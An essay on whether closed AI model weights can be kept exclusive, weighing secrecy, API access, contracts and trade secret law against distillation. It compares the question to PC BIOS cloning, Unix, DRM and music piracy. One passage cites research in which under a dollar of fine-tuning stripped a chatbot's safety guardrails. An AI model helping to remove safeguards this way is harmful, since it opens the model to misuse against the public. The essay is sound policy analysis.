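# Can Capable AI Models Be Kept Enclosed? Closed Weights, Controlled Access and Licensing

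## What it means to enclose an AI model, and when an enclosure is stable

To enclose something that many people could use at once is to make it available only on an owner's terms, through secrecy, technical control, contract or law. The term comes from the fencing of common land in England. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now enclose their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by selling the use of them while keeping them on servers the companies control. Other developers, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, have published models that anyone can download and run.

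Developers of closed models spend very large sums expecting their barriers to hold long enough to make the investment profitable. Governments and safety researchers have a different stake in these barriers, since a model that helps a biologist or a programmer can also help someone who means harm. The barriers may not last because, unlike enclosed land, an enclosed model can be used to create another. A rival can train a new model on its answers, and a capable model can write software and help train other models for anyone who uses it.

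### Weights, APIs and open-weight release

A trained language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for a tiered approach to releasing models, defines them as the parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that weights do nothing without "inference software" to carry out the arithmetic, but that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite this software easily. A thief would therefore want the weights, because whoever has them and enough computing power (compute) can run the model.

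Most customers never handle a model's weights. They use an application programming interface, or API, through which a program sends a request to a model on someone else's servers and gets an answer back. The owner of the servers can log, filter, charge for or refuse each request. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights secret and outsiders can use it only through the developer or its partners. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says that such a user sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The procedure in between is hidden, and may involve several models and processing before and after them. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the user can also see the full probability distribution that the model calculates for any input.

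"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places the release options on a spectrum. At one end is Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use. Next are Anthropic's Claude 4, which was available through an API, and OpenAI's GPT-5, whose API also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own needs). Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 could be downloaded. At the other end are releases whose weights, data and code are all free to use.

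The important distinction on this spectrum is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers keep a degree of operational control until a model can be downloaded, and have none after that. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), they lose the power to decide who gets access, watch for abuse, withdraw a release, and repair a flaw for everybody at once. The framework, a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, describes release as one-directional. An owner can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close it again afterwards.

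### From common land to knowledge

English landowners enclosed commons by various means from the fifteenth century to the nineteenth. Villagers had grazed animals and planted crops on much of this land for generations. Landowners enclosed a large part of it through Parliament, which passed more than 4,000 Enclosure Acts between the middle of the eighteenth century and the nineteenth, according to Nwachukwu (2026) in *We are in a digital version of the enclosures*.

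The legal scholar James Boyle applied the idea of enclosure to knowledge in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003). He had made the argument more briefly in *Fencing off ideas* (2002), citing gene sequences, databases and business methods as newly enclosed goods. Defenders of enclosing land held that a landlord would not pay for drainage or rotate crops unless the extra yield was his, and defenders of enclosing knowledge say much the same about drug research. Boyle objected in particular that land is a rival good, meaning that one use interferes with another, as sheep on a field get in the way of wheat. One person's use of a song file or a gene sequence takes nothing from another's, so these goods are non-rival and the danger of overuse, which justified many enclosures of land, mostly disappears.

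The remaining problem is how to pay for the work in the first place. Boyle disputed a popular argument that the law must get stricter as copying gets cheaper. He imagined a line from a monk transcribing Aristotle, through the printing press and the photocopier, to the internet. The monk needs no copyright because physical control of the manuscript is enough, while at the internet end the advocates of strong rights want nearly perfect control. Boyle answered that cheap copying also cuts the cost of production and distribution and enlarges the market, so an owner might earn more from a large market with some unauthorized copying than from a small, tightly controlled one. He admitted that the evidence could not settle the matter.

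AI models are only partly non-rival. Weights are files, so like songs they can be copied for almost nothing, and one person's use of a copy doesn't stop anyone else from using theirs. Running a model is rival, because each answer occupies a processor that could have been working for someone else. An owner who never releases the weights can exclude others mainly by keeping possession of the file, whereas a record company relies on copyright. Much of the argument over enclosure, old and new, is about whether it is just. How long an enclosure lasts is a separate question, and depends on the kind of barriers that protect it.

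### Secrecy, controlled access, contract and law

Secrecy keeps the weights on the owner's machines and the training methods inside the company. It is the strongest of the barriers while it holds, because nobody can run a file they do not have. But one theft or leak can permanently end secrecy for that model. Toby Shevlane observed in *Structured Access* (2022) that people who share information cannot take it back or stop the recipient from passing it on. Methods leak more slowly, through published papers and engineers who change jobs, and a former employer may get little help from the courts. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over confidential information from former xAI staff, a California federal judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against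 OpenAI*.

Controlled access lets people use a model without having its weights. OpenAI chose this route for its language model GPT-3 in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly out of concern that people could use an openly released model for harm, such as mass-producing disinformation. Shevlane later made a general safety case for the emerging practice, which he called structured access. He pointed out that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which does useful work when run on the right computer. Publishing the file gives away both, whereas a developer with an API can let people use the tool and keep the information private. This requires two types of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls prevent users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or making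 another one like it.

Shevlane took GPT-3 as an early example. OpenAI approved its users and decided what they could use it for. It allowed keyword extraction, forbade spam, and judged social media posts case by case. It could also monitor the traffic, cut off anyone who broke the rules, and change the rules later. Partial release without an API had worked badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full working model. Shevlane concluded that partial disclosure has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for good uses but not for bad ones. He answered the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers by saying that governments or independent bodies could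 set the terms of access.

An API is vulnerable because it has to show customers the model's outputs. Shevlane himself named training a new model on those outputs as a threat, and suggested quotas on the number of queries. Quotas slow copying but also limit legitimate customers. Extra features, such as fine-tuning, create further weaknesses. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service produced a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails.

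Contract terms forbid uses that the interface cannot prevent. Model developers commonly prohibit uses ranging from disinformation to building a competing model, and they usually punish violations by closing the user's account. OpenAI did this to a developer who had used its model to make a talking "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. As of early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms, and they doubted that one would succeed. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a competitor that never accepted the terms can train on answers a user posts online without breaching them. Some American courts also will not enforce a contract term against copying something that copyright law leaves free to copy. The owner of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user by closing an account, because there is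 no account to close.

Law can bind people who never signed a contract, but existing law fits models badly. Henderson and Lemley argue that neither a model's outputs nor its weights are likely to qualify for copyright in the United States. The Copyright Office does not register work that a machine produces without human creative input. Weights also come from an automated process, and even if a court found a human author, it might well treat them as functional and therefore outside copyright. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said AI companies have turned to trade secret law partly because they have little other protection.

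Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* adds that the owner must prove the other side used improper means, which is the most important condition here. Reverse engineering a public product is proper. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's commentary, discusses how this applies to distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A competitor who pays for an API and studies the answers closely resembles someone who buys a machine and takes it apart, but the competitor is after the learned abilities behind the answers, which the owner never put on sale. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the firm, told the New York Times in June 2026 that the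 legality was "not clear", and the firm's account of the article adds that courts had not explicitly decided whether distillation breaks federal trade secret law.

Legislatures can create new barriers to copying. In April 2026, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which targets foreign adversaries that extract technical features from closed American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the bill would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions on them, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Sanctions can discourage copying by companies that want to trade with the United States, but they do not remove copies already made.

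### Three meanings of "stable"

People who argue about whether closed models can last often mean different things by it. They may mean that no thief takes the weights, no customer evades the rules, and no rival trains on the outputs. They may mean that rivals stay behind regardless of what they take. Or they may mean that the owner still earns enough, or gains enough time, to justify the cost of the barrier.

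A barrier can fail the first test and pass the third. Suppose rivals harvest answers from an API for months and end up with a model somewhat worse than the original. They have got past the barrier, but the owner may have sold enough in the meantime to pay for the model and be about to release a better one. This is Boyle's large market with leaks. The reverse can also happen. If a competitor independently develops an equally good model and publishes it a month after launch, the owner loses the investment even though nobody got past the barrier.

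A different test matters when the goal is safety. A company can tolerate ten unauthorised users out of a million, but if a model could help someone make a weapon, even one may be too many. Tse and colleagues note that once one person has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model, the altered version can spread to many others. Even so, a temporary enclosure can also be useful for safety. If only trusted people have a model that finds software flaws for the first few months, they can use that time to fix the flaws.

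### A simple formula for the return

For the commercial version of the third test a rough sum is enough. Call the level of the most capable models at a given date the frontier, and the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model reaching it the lag. Then:

return = (monthly margin while exclusive × lag) + (monthly margin afterwards × remaining life) − cost

The margin is the owner's monthly revenue minus the cost of running the service. The remaining life is the time from the end of the lag until the model goes out of use.

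In an invented example, a model costs $3 billion to develop and has a life of 12 months. It earns a margin of $500 million a month until a comparable model is free to download, and $100 million a month afterwards. With a lag of 4 months, the owner earns $2 billion before the free model appears and $800 million in the remaining 8 months, for a total of $2.8 billion and a loss of $200 million. With a lag of 7 months, the owner earns $3.5 billion before and $500 million after, for a gain of $1 billion. Each extra month of lag is worth $400 million, the difference between the two monthly margins, and the owner breaks even at a lag of four and a half months.

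On these figures, a three-month difference in the lag separates a failed investment from a very good one, so the length of real lags matters a great deal. *Beyond the Binary* puts it at only a few months. But the return also depends on other terms, such as the later margin. If loyal customers keep that margin at $200 million, an investment with a 4-month lag gains $600 million instead of losing $200 million. The calculation also omits that margins seldom fall in one step, that an owner may cut prices before a rival arrives, and that part of the cost of one model usually goes into methods that serve the next.

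### Reasons to expect failure, and reasons to expect survival

A well-known early argument that enclosures are fragile appeared in a leaked 2023 Google memo, which claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". One reason for thinking so is that a model's outputs can be used to train competing models. Henderson and Lemley describe how researchers use strong models to label data and write training texts, then train small specialised models that compete with the expensive ones on particular tasks. If this also works for general ability, every sale through an API slightly reduces the seller's lead. It may work less well there, because a set of answers covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask.

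Independent discovery does not require access to a company's model. Engineers at rival companies read the same papers and try similar ideas, and when they hear that a method has worked elsewhere, they know where to look. Restricting access to one company's weights cannot prevent this, and contract and trade secret law do not prohibit honest rediscovery.

The newest argument is that customers can use a capable system to build its substitute. If a model is good enough at coding and reasoning, they can use it to write the training code for a competitor or reconstruct secrets from public traces. The law firm DLA Piper expects litigants to feed patents, publications and redacted court papers into AI tools and ask the tools to fill in the gaps, to show that a supposed secret was easy to discover all along. On this view, enclosure gets harder as models get better, because the owner is renting out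 a tool that customers can use to get around it.

On the other hand, compute is scarce. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Scarce compute would limit commercial use too. Most firms lack the machines to make much use of a free download, but large cloud companies have them, so scarce compute probably holds back small users more than large rivals.

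Constant replacement may matter more. A rival who needs four months to match a model gains little if the owner releases a better one in the fourth month. But the owner must recover each model's cost before replacing it. At the invented margin of $500 million a month, a model replaced after four months must cost less than $2 billion, so the $3 billion model would lose money even if no rival ever matched it. Customers such as banks and hospitals also want a reliable service, support when it fails, and a company to hold responsible, and they may keep paying for these after an equal model is free. In the formula, this raises the margin after the lag.

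The owner can also decline to release the model. In one of Shevlane's examples, DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about proteins of the COVID-19 virus without giving them any interface to the system. Rivals learn very little from an unreleased model, and because a release cannot be undone, an owner who waits keeps every later choice. But the owner forgoes the entire exclusive margin unless it can use the model profitably inside the company, and a competitor may publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

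## Rebuilding closed software: the IBM PC and Unix

Software companies were trying to enclose easily copied products decades before large language models existed. IBM and AT&T had copyright and well-funded lawyers to protect the IBM Personal Computer and the Unix operating system, but rivals wrote new programs that did the same job. This took them about a year for the IBM PC and well over a decade for Unix.

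### The one closed part of the PC

IBM launched the PC in August 1981. It built nearly all of the machine from parts that anyone could buy, and Microsoft owned the operating system and could license it to other manufacturers. The exception was the basic input/output system (BIOS), a small program on a read-only memory (ROM) chip. According to Maher's *Send in the Clones* (2014), the BIOS checked the hardware when the machine started and loaded the operating system from disk. It also contained routines that other programs constantly used to read a disk, detect a keystroke or display text. A computer without an equivalent BIOS could not run much of the software written for the PC.

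The BIOS was not a huge undertaking. David Bradley, who wrote its code, joined the PC team in September 1980, less than a year before the launch, according to Thomsen's interview with him, *IBM PC*. The BIOS became valuable because so many other people's programs depended on it.

IBM printed the complete listing of the code in a technical manual. Cringely (2013), in *Chapter Nine*, calls this a trap. Copyright protects particular lines of code and not the functions they perform, so a rival could legally write different code for the same functions. But with the listing in print, the rival would struggle to show that its programmers had never read it. IBM's managers also felt safe because they believed that competitors would always pay more for parts, and so could not sell a compatible machine, or clone, profitably at a competitive price.

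Some companies copied the BIOS. When IBM noticed two of them, Corona and Eagle, in early 1984, it sued and quickly forced their machines off the market. The Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones* records that Eagle then engineered its own BIOS. The law on such copying was already clear. In August 1983, a federal appeals court had rejected the argument of Franklin, which made an Apple II clone, that code readable only by a machine could not be copyrighted.

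### How Compaq and Phoenix rebuilt it

The legal way to copy the BIOS was clean-room reimplementation, which separates the people who study the original from those who write the new version. The museum credits Columbia Data Products with the first PC clone made this way. Compaq, which three managers from Texas Instruments founded in 1982, had much more success with the method.

Rod Canion, one of the three, described the procedure in Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*. Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. One programmer therefore read the listing and wrote a specification of what each part did, without reproducing the code. A colleague who had never seen the listing then wrote a new program from the specification.

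Maher says instead that Compaq distrusted IBM's published specifications and worked out by trial and error what response each of the thirty biggest applications on the market needed from the BIOS. Canion was there, but he gave his account about thirty years later. The two methods would also have worked well together, since a specification gives the intended behaviour and testing exposes the quirks. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator, which made heavy use of those quirks, became the usual tests of compatibility.

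Cringely says rebuilding the BIOS cost $1 million and took fifteen senior programmers several months. Canion's interviewer says the project took nine months. Compaq unveiled its portable computer in November 1982, fifteen months after IBM launched its PC. In its first year of sales, Compaq took in $111 million from roughly 50,000 machines, and the rebuilt BIOS had cost less than one percent of that.

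Phoenix Technologies, a software company, did more damage to IBM by selling its rebuilt BIOS to other PC makers. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* describes a similar division of labour, in which engineers who had read IBM's listings wrote specifications for "clean" engineers who had not. Phoenix sought out programmers used to a Texas Instruments processor instead of the PC's Intel chip, so that they would not write code like IBM's out of habit. In spring 1984 Phoenix and a competitor, Award Software, both offered a legal BIOS for licence. Phoenix charged $25 a chip, and small firms that could never have paid for their own clean room were soon selling PCs for 30 percent less than IBM.

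After the court ruling, makers of Apple II clones also had to write their own ROMs, but Maher says that none fully succeeded. Programmers had exploited every oddity of the Apple II's built-in code, down to the exact time each routine took, so a legal clone could not run some of the software. Small differences caused fewer problems on the PC because IBM had designed it to be expanded with new parts.

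### What happened to IBM

IBM's sales did not suffer at first. After Compaq's announcement, it sold 538,000 PCs in 1983 and 1,375,000 in 1984. Because the market was growing so fast, much of IBM's return came after the lag in the earlier formula had ended. This is close to Boyle's large market with leaks.

IBM's share of the market fell, but the figures are hard to reconcile. TechRadar's *A comprehensive history of the PC* reports that it dropped from 76 percent in 1983 to 26 percent in 1986. IT Business puts it at almost 45 percent in 1986, and Cringely says it peaked just above 40 percent in the early 1980s. The sources probably count different sets of machines. Maher reports that clones outsold IBM's PCs by 1986, which is compatible with either figure for that year.

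In 1984 IBM tried to stay ahead by cutting prices and introducing a faster machine, the PC-AT. But IBM now needed three years to develop a new computer, and Compaq cloned the AT in six months. In late 1985 a start-up called Chips and Technologies began selling a $72.40 set of five chips that did the work of sixty-three on the AT's main circuit board. Clone makers could then build an AT for less than it cost IBM, which disproved the old belief about the price of parts. In 1986 Compaq released a PC with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did.

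IBM tried again to enclose the PC in 1987, this time with patents. Its new PS/2 computers moved data internally through a system called the Micro Channel, which IBM expected clone makers to pay to license. A clean room is no defence against a patent, which applies even if a rival develops the same invention independently. According to The World's *'Silicon cowboys'* (2016), Compaq and eight other companies responded by developing a system that worked with existing equipment and giving it to the industry free. Canion recalled that the contest was close, and that IBM was selling millions of PS/2s and other manufacturers were already buying licences. *The IBM PC*, a historian's column in *Communications of the ACM*, concludes that IBM ended up isolated, and notes that by 1994 it had lost first place in the PC market. Tech Monitor reported that IBM later offered licences for its own BIOS, sold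 through Phoenix.

Much of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel, because every clone needed an operating system and a processor. Microsoft licensed its system to clone makers on better terms than it had got from IBM. The rebuilt BIOS ended IBM's control of the PC but enlarged the market for Microsoft's closed operating system.

### Unix

Rebuilding Unix was a far bigger job than rebuilding a BIOS. Programmers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories started Unix in 1969. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T out of businesses other than communications, so it licensed the source code (the version people can read and edit) to universities for a nominal fee and offered no support. Students learned from the code, and the University of California, Berkeley, distributed an extended version called BSD. In 1979 AT&T began to restrict the use of the source code in teaching, and after the break-up of its telephone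 monopoly in 1984 it was free to sell Unix commercially. Companies such as Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and IBM sold their own closed versions under licence.

In September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced GNU, a project to write a complete Unix-compatible system that anyone could use, change and share. He and his collaborators were able to replace Unix one program at a time because it consists of many small tools with documented behaviour. The project's coding standards told contributors not to consult Unix source code while working on GNU. This rule was looser than Phoenix's procedure but served the same purpose. By 1991 GNU had an editor, a compiler and most of the other tools, but no working kernel, the central program that controls the hardware.

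Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, supplied one. He had been using MINIX, a small Unix-like system that the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum had written for teaching after AT&T restricted its Unix code. Torvalds released the first version of Linux in September 1991 and version 1.0 in March 1994, more than ten years after Stallman's announcement.

Berkeley's programmers were meanwhile replacing the AT&T code in BSD, helped by hundreds of volunteers who rewrote utilities from their published descriptions. In 1991 the university released a nearly complete system that it considered free of AT&T's code. The company BSDi finished it and sold it for far less than an AT&T source licence. AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories sued BSDi in 1992 and then the university as well. A judge refused to stop distribution during the case, and the parties settled in early 1994. Berkeley had to remove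 only three of some 18,000 files, but the suit had left BSD's legal status uncertain for almost two years, while Linux, which had no AT&T code, gained users.

A later legal challenge to Linux failed. The SCO Group, which claimed to own Unix, sued IBM in 2003 for $1 billion, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. SCO filed for bankruptcy in 2007, and in 2010 a jury found that Novell, which had bought Unix from AT&T, had never transferred the copyrights to SCO. IBM settled the remaining claims in 2021 for $14.25 million.

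Commercial Unix survived for years alongside its free replacement, Linux. Sun's annual revenue peaked at about $18 billion in 2001, ten years after the first version of Linux, partly because Sun sold its closed system with its own hardware and support. Linux won the market for large computers gradually, and by November 2017 it ran on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers.

### What the courts allowed

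Compaq and Phoenix relied on copyright law's distinction between a system and a description of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) traces this distinction to an 1880 Supreme Court decision, under which the author of a book on an accounting system owned the description but not the system. Anyone rebuilding software still has to find out what the original does, and most companies do not print their code in a manual as IBM did.

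To make games for Sega's Genesis console, the video game company Accolade bought a console and three game cartridges and disassembled the games, converting their machine code into a form people could read. Its engineers then wrote a manual describing only what a game needed to run on the Genesis, and Accolade wrote its own games from the manual. Sega sued because disassembly had involved copying its programs in full. In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (1992), Judge Reinhardt, writing for a federal appeals court, agreed that such copying can infringe copyright even when none of the copied code survives in the finished product. But he held that it is fair use, a permitted exception, if disassembly is the only way to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect and the copier has a legitimate reason to want them.

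Reinhardt dismissed the suggestion that Accolade should have used a clean room, because Accolade could not have written the specification without first disassembling code. He reasoned that if disassembly were always unlawful, copyright would give Sega a monopoly over functions that only a patent can protect, and Sega had no patent on the console. He also rejected the argument that Accolade was free-riding on Sega's investment.

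Reinhardt's ruling had limits. Sega could still sue over the finished games if they copied too much, and the ruling concerned cartridges that Accolade had bought in a shop. In a similar case the same year, Atari had used an illicitly obtained copy of Nintendo's source code. Another appeals court held that this disqualified reverse engineering that would otherwise have been fair use (Tener, 1993, *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*). In 1998 Congress gave separate legal protection to technical locks, including those on films and music.

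*Google v. Oracle* concerned copied code that stayed in a rival's finished product. Google wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to write for its Android phones. Java comes with an API, here a catalogue of ready-made functions that a program can call, such as one that returns the larger of two numbers. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions (the implementing code) but copied about 11,500 lines that name and organise them (the declaring code). Oracle, which owned Java, sued in 2010.

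The Supreme Court ruled for Google in April 2021, by six votes to two. The majority considered the declaring code closely tied to ideas that nobody can own, and stressed that programmers had already invested time in learning it. Google had copied 0.4 percent of the Java API, and a jury had found that Android did not harm the market for Java. But the Court did not decide whether declaring code can be copyrighted. It assumed so "purely for argument's sake", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that Google had taken the heart of the API and ruined Oracle's potential market.

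The decision formally covers one company's reuse of one interface, but in practice it makes suits over interfaces much harder to win. Thomas doubted that any protection for declaring code would remain. The decision does not permit copying implementing code, and neither ruling gives a rival the right to see a program its owner has never distributed.

### Why Windows and Office survived

If clean-room work is legal and often cheap, it seems strange that free alternatives haven't displaced Microsoft's products. Work began in 1993 on Wine, free software for running Windows programs on other systems, and OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, reached version 1.0 in 2002. Yet in 2025 Windows still ran most of the world's desktop computers, and businesses still paid for Office.

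File formats are part of the reason. For years Microsoft did not publish full specifications of the formats in which Word and Excel saved documents, so rivals had to work them out from examples. A free program could open most documents but still misplace a table or lose a formula, and a business that exchanged contracts with clients would pay to avoid that. Even after Microsoft published the older formats in 2008, developers had to reproduce behaviour that Word and Excel had accumulated over decades.

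The number of existing users and programs, or installed base, matters even more. According to Cringely's history of the early PC, Hewlett-Packard, DEC and Tandy all sold computers that beat IBM's on power or features, and all failed because their machines could not use the same software and accessories. Hewlett-Packard failed even though it paid for its own version of Lotus 1-2-3. The demand for compatibility that rewarded exact clones of the PC later protected Windows, because Windows was much larger than a BIOS and changed faster, and free substitutes never matched it exactly. The city of Munich moved about 15,000 desktops to Linux over roughly a decade, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

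Many customers also pay for support. Red Hat built a large business selling maintenance for Linux, although the software is free, and IBM bought the company in 2019 for $34 billion.

Online services have the best protection, because their code never leaves the server. Accolade could buy Sega's cartridges and take them apart, but a rival of Google's search engine sees only a search box and a page of results. Hosted services can also build on free software without releasing their own code. The usual licence for Linux requires a company to share its changes when it distributes the program, but running the program on its own servers does not count as distribution. Google could therefore run its search engine on Linux and keep the search code closed.

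### From the BIOS to a model

A closed model resembles Google's search engine more than IBM's BIOS. The customer has nothing to disassemble, so the right that Accolade won is of little use to a competitor.

No one can write down what a model does the way Compaq's programmer wrote down what the BIOS did. The BIOS had a limited set of routines with a correct response to each, and its rebuilders could test their version until every program ran. A language model can receive practically any text, and even its developers have no complete specification of how it will respond. A rival that wants the same abilities has to train a model, which takes data and a great deal of compute as well as engineers. Compaq needed only a million dollars and fifteen programmers, and AI agents that rewrite software are making such labour even cheaper, but neither a budget of that size nor cheaper programming comes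 close to replacing the computing power needed to train a frontier model.

In other respects a model is easier to replace. A PC clone had to run programs such as Flight Simulator without crashing, but a rival model can word its answers differently, make different mistakes and still do a customer's work. Requests and answers are mostly ordinary text, so no file format ties customers to one supplier as Word's did. Programs for running open-weight models often accept requests in OpenAI's own format, and a business can sometimes switch by changing an address and a few settings. It may still have to rewrite prompts and repeat its tests, but that is much less work than moving a city government off Windows.

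Compaq used a clean room to keep IBM's code away from its programmers because the code was copyrighted. In distillation, a rival trains its new model directly on the original model's answers. If Henderson and Lemley are right that those answers probably aren't protected by copyright, the rival has no copyright reason to keep them out.

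## Copy protection on films, music and games

Compaq had to write a new BIOS before it could compete with IBM, but someone who wants a free film or song only has to copy it. Film studios, record companies and game publishers therefore put technical locks, known as digital rights management (DRM), on their products. These locks have a structural weakness, because paying customers can only watch a film if the studio supplies the means of unlocking it along with the locked film. Some of the millions of customers will be skilled engineers with plenty of time, and only one of them has to break the lock, because an unlocked copy plays for everybody.

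### The darknet argument

Four Microsoft engineers turned this weakness into a general argument in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copied works, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) They made three assumptions:

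1. Some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

If all three hold, a lock cannot keep a popular work out of circulation. An expert breaks the lock, or a copy leaks before the lock is applied, and everyone else downloads that copy without any skill. The blog Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere". The engineers added that the method of breaking a lock can spread the same way. Some locks are designed so that breaking one player reveals nothing about the next, but most commercial systems of the time did not achieve this.

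The argument depends on how fast copies travel. Even a sophisticated lock would be useless if every interested person could get a copy instantly, while even a weak one would work well if people could share only within small, isolated groups, since each group would need its own expert to break it. Real networks lie between these extremes, and the engineers thought the law could slow them mainly by attacking their searchable indexes. They expected groups of friends to keep swapping files whatever the courts did.

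They also considered putting a detector in every player to look for a hidden mark in the film or song and refuse to play unauthorised copies. They thought this hopeless because customers would prefer players without detectors, so Congress would have to make detectors compulsory, and pirates would soon learn to remove the marks. A Senate bill along these lines never became law.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost. It argued that a seller would probably earn more without copy protection, because a locked song is less useful than the same song from a file-sharing network. This advice has since had different results for films, music and games.

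### DVDs and DeCSS

American shops began selling DVDs in March 1997, with films encrypted using the Content Scramble System (CSS). According to The IT Law Wiki, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian named Jon Johansen and two other people broke CSS in September 1999, about two and a half years later. DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption, was soon online.

The studios turned to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that protects technical locks. It prohibits both bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools for doing so. A studio can therefore sue over the tool without showing that anyone used it to copy a film. Eight studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600* and had put DeCSS on its website. They won in 2000, and the Second Circuit appeals court upheld the result in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).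 The judges accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but held that Congress could restrict DeCSS because of what the program did when someone ran it. *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking* (Hilden, 2001) points out that the ruling also barred Corley from linking to copies on other websites.

The law also affected people who had no interest in pirating films. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had studied copy protection on digital music, was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

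None of this removed DeCSS from circulation. Biddle and colleagues wrote that it had spread around the world on websites, in newsgroups and even on T-shirts. But the law kept copying software out of ordinary shops. In 2004 a court ordered 321 Studios, an American company, to stop selling its popular DVD copying program, and the company closed within months. Free DVD copying programs were still available, but people had to look for them.

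DVDs still sold extremely well, and American spending on them kept rising until about 2006, seven years after DeCSS broke their copy protection. This was partly because films took so long to download. In 2002 most users of file-sharing networks still had modems that received 56,000 bits a second, so a song took about ten minutes to download and a compressed film took more than a day, while renting a film cost a few dollars. The first two assumptions held for films almost immediately, but the third took years to become true.

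### Music from Napster to streaming

The record companies had less time. Song files were small, and the compact discs the companies had sold since the early 1980s had no encryption, so anyone with a computer could turn a CD into music files.

Napster, a free program launched in 1999, let users download music files from one another's computers. The files stayed on users' machines, but Napster kept the searchable index of them, so the record companies could sue it. A court first ordered Napster to block certain searches and then to police the network for all copyrighted music. Its library shrank, users left, and it shut down in July 2001. Later programs such as Gnutella worked without a central index. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that companies could be liable for promoting such software as a way to infringe copyright. The record companies also sued about 35,000 Americans between 2003 and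 2008, then abandoned the campaign.

Legal music downloads began on a large scale in April 2003, when Apple opened its iTunes store. The store charged 99 cents a song and limited the number of computers that could play each purchase. In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, argued that the record companies should stop requiring such locks. He noted that online shops had sold fewer than 2 billion locked songs the year before, while the record companies had sold over 20 billion songs on CDs with no lock. Pirates didn't need to break the lock on a download if they could copy the same song from a CD.

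In April 2007 EMI, the smallest of the four major record companies, agreed to sell songs without DRM. The other three followed by January 2008, but at first they sold these songs through Amazon and not through Apple. They had discovered that DRM strengthened Apple when it negotiated prices. Apple's DRM worked only with Apple's software and players, so every song a customer bought on iTunes made it more expensive to leave Apple. Songs without DRM played on any device, which allowed Amazon to compete. In January 2009 Apple announced that it would remove DRM from its whole catalogue, and the record companies got the flexible prices they had wanted.

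In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (2018), Laurina Zhang compared albums from companies that dropped DRM at different times and found that digital sales rose by about 10 percent afterwards. Less popular albums gained about 30 percent, and the best sellers gained nothing. This supports the Microsoft engineers' prediction, at least for music already available elsewhere without DRM.

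DRM then returned with streaming. Spotify, which opened in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011, encrypts the songs that subscribers save to their phones, and subscribers lose access when they stop paying. This is stricter than the DRM on iTunes, but few customers seem to mind, probably because they are paying for a month of access to nearly all music and do not expect to own any of it.

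### Why the music business recovered

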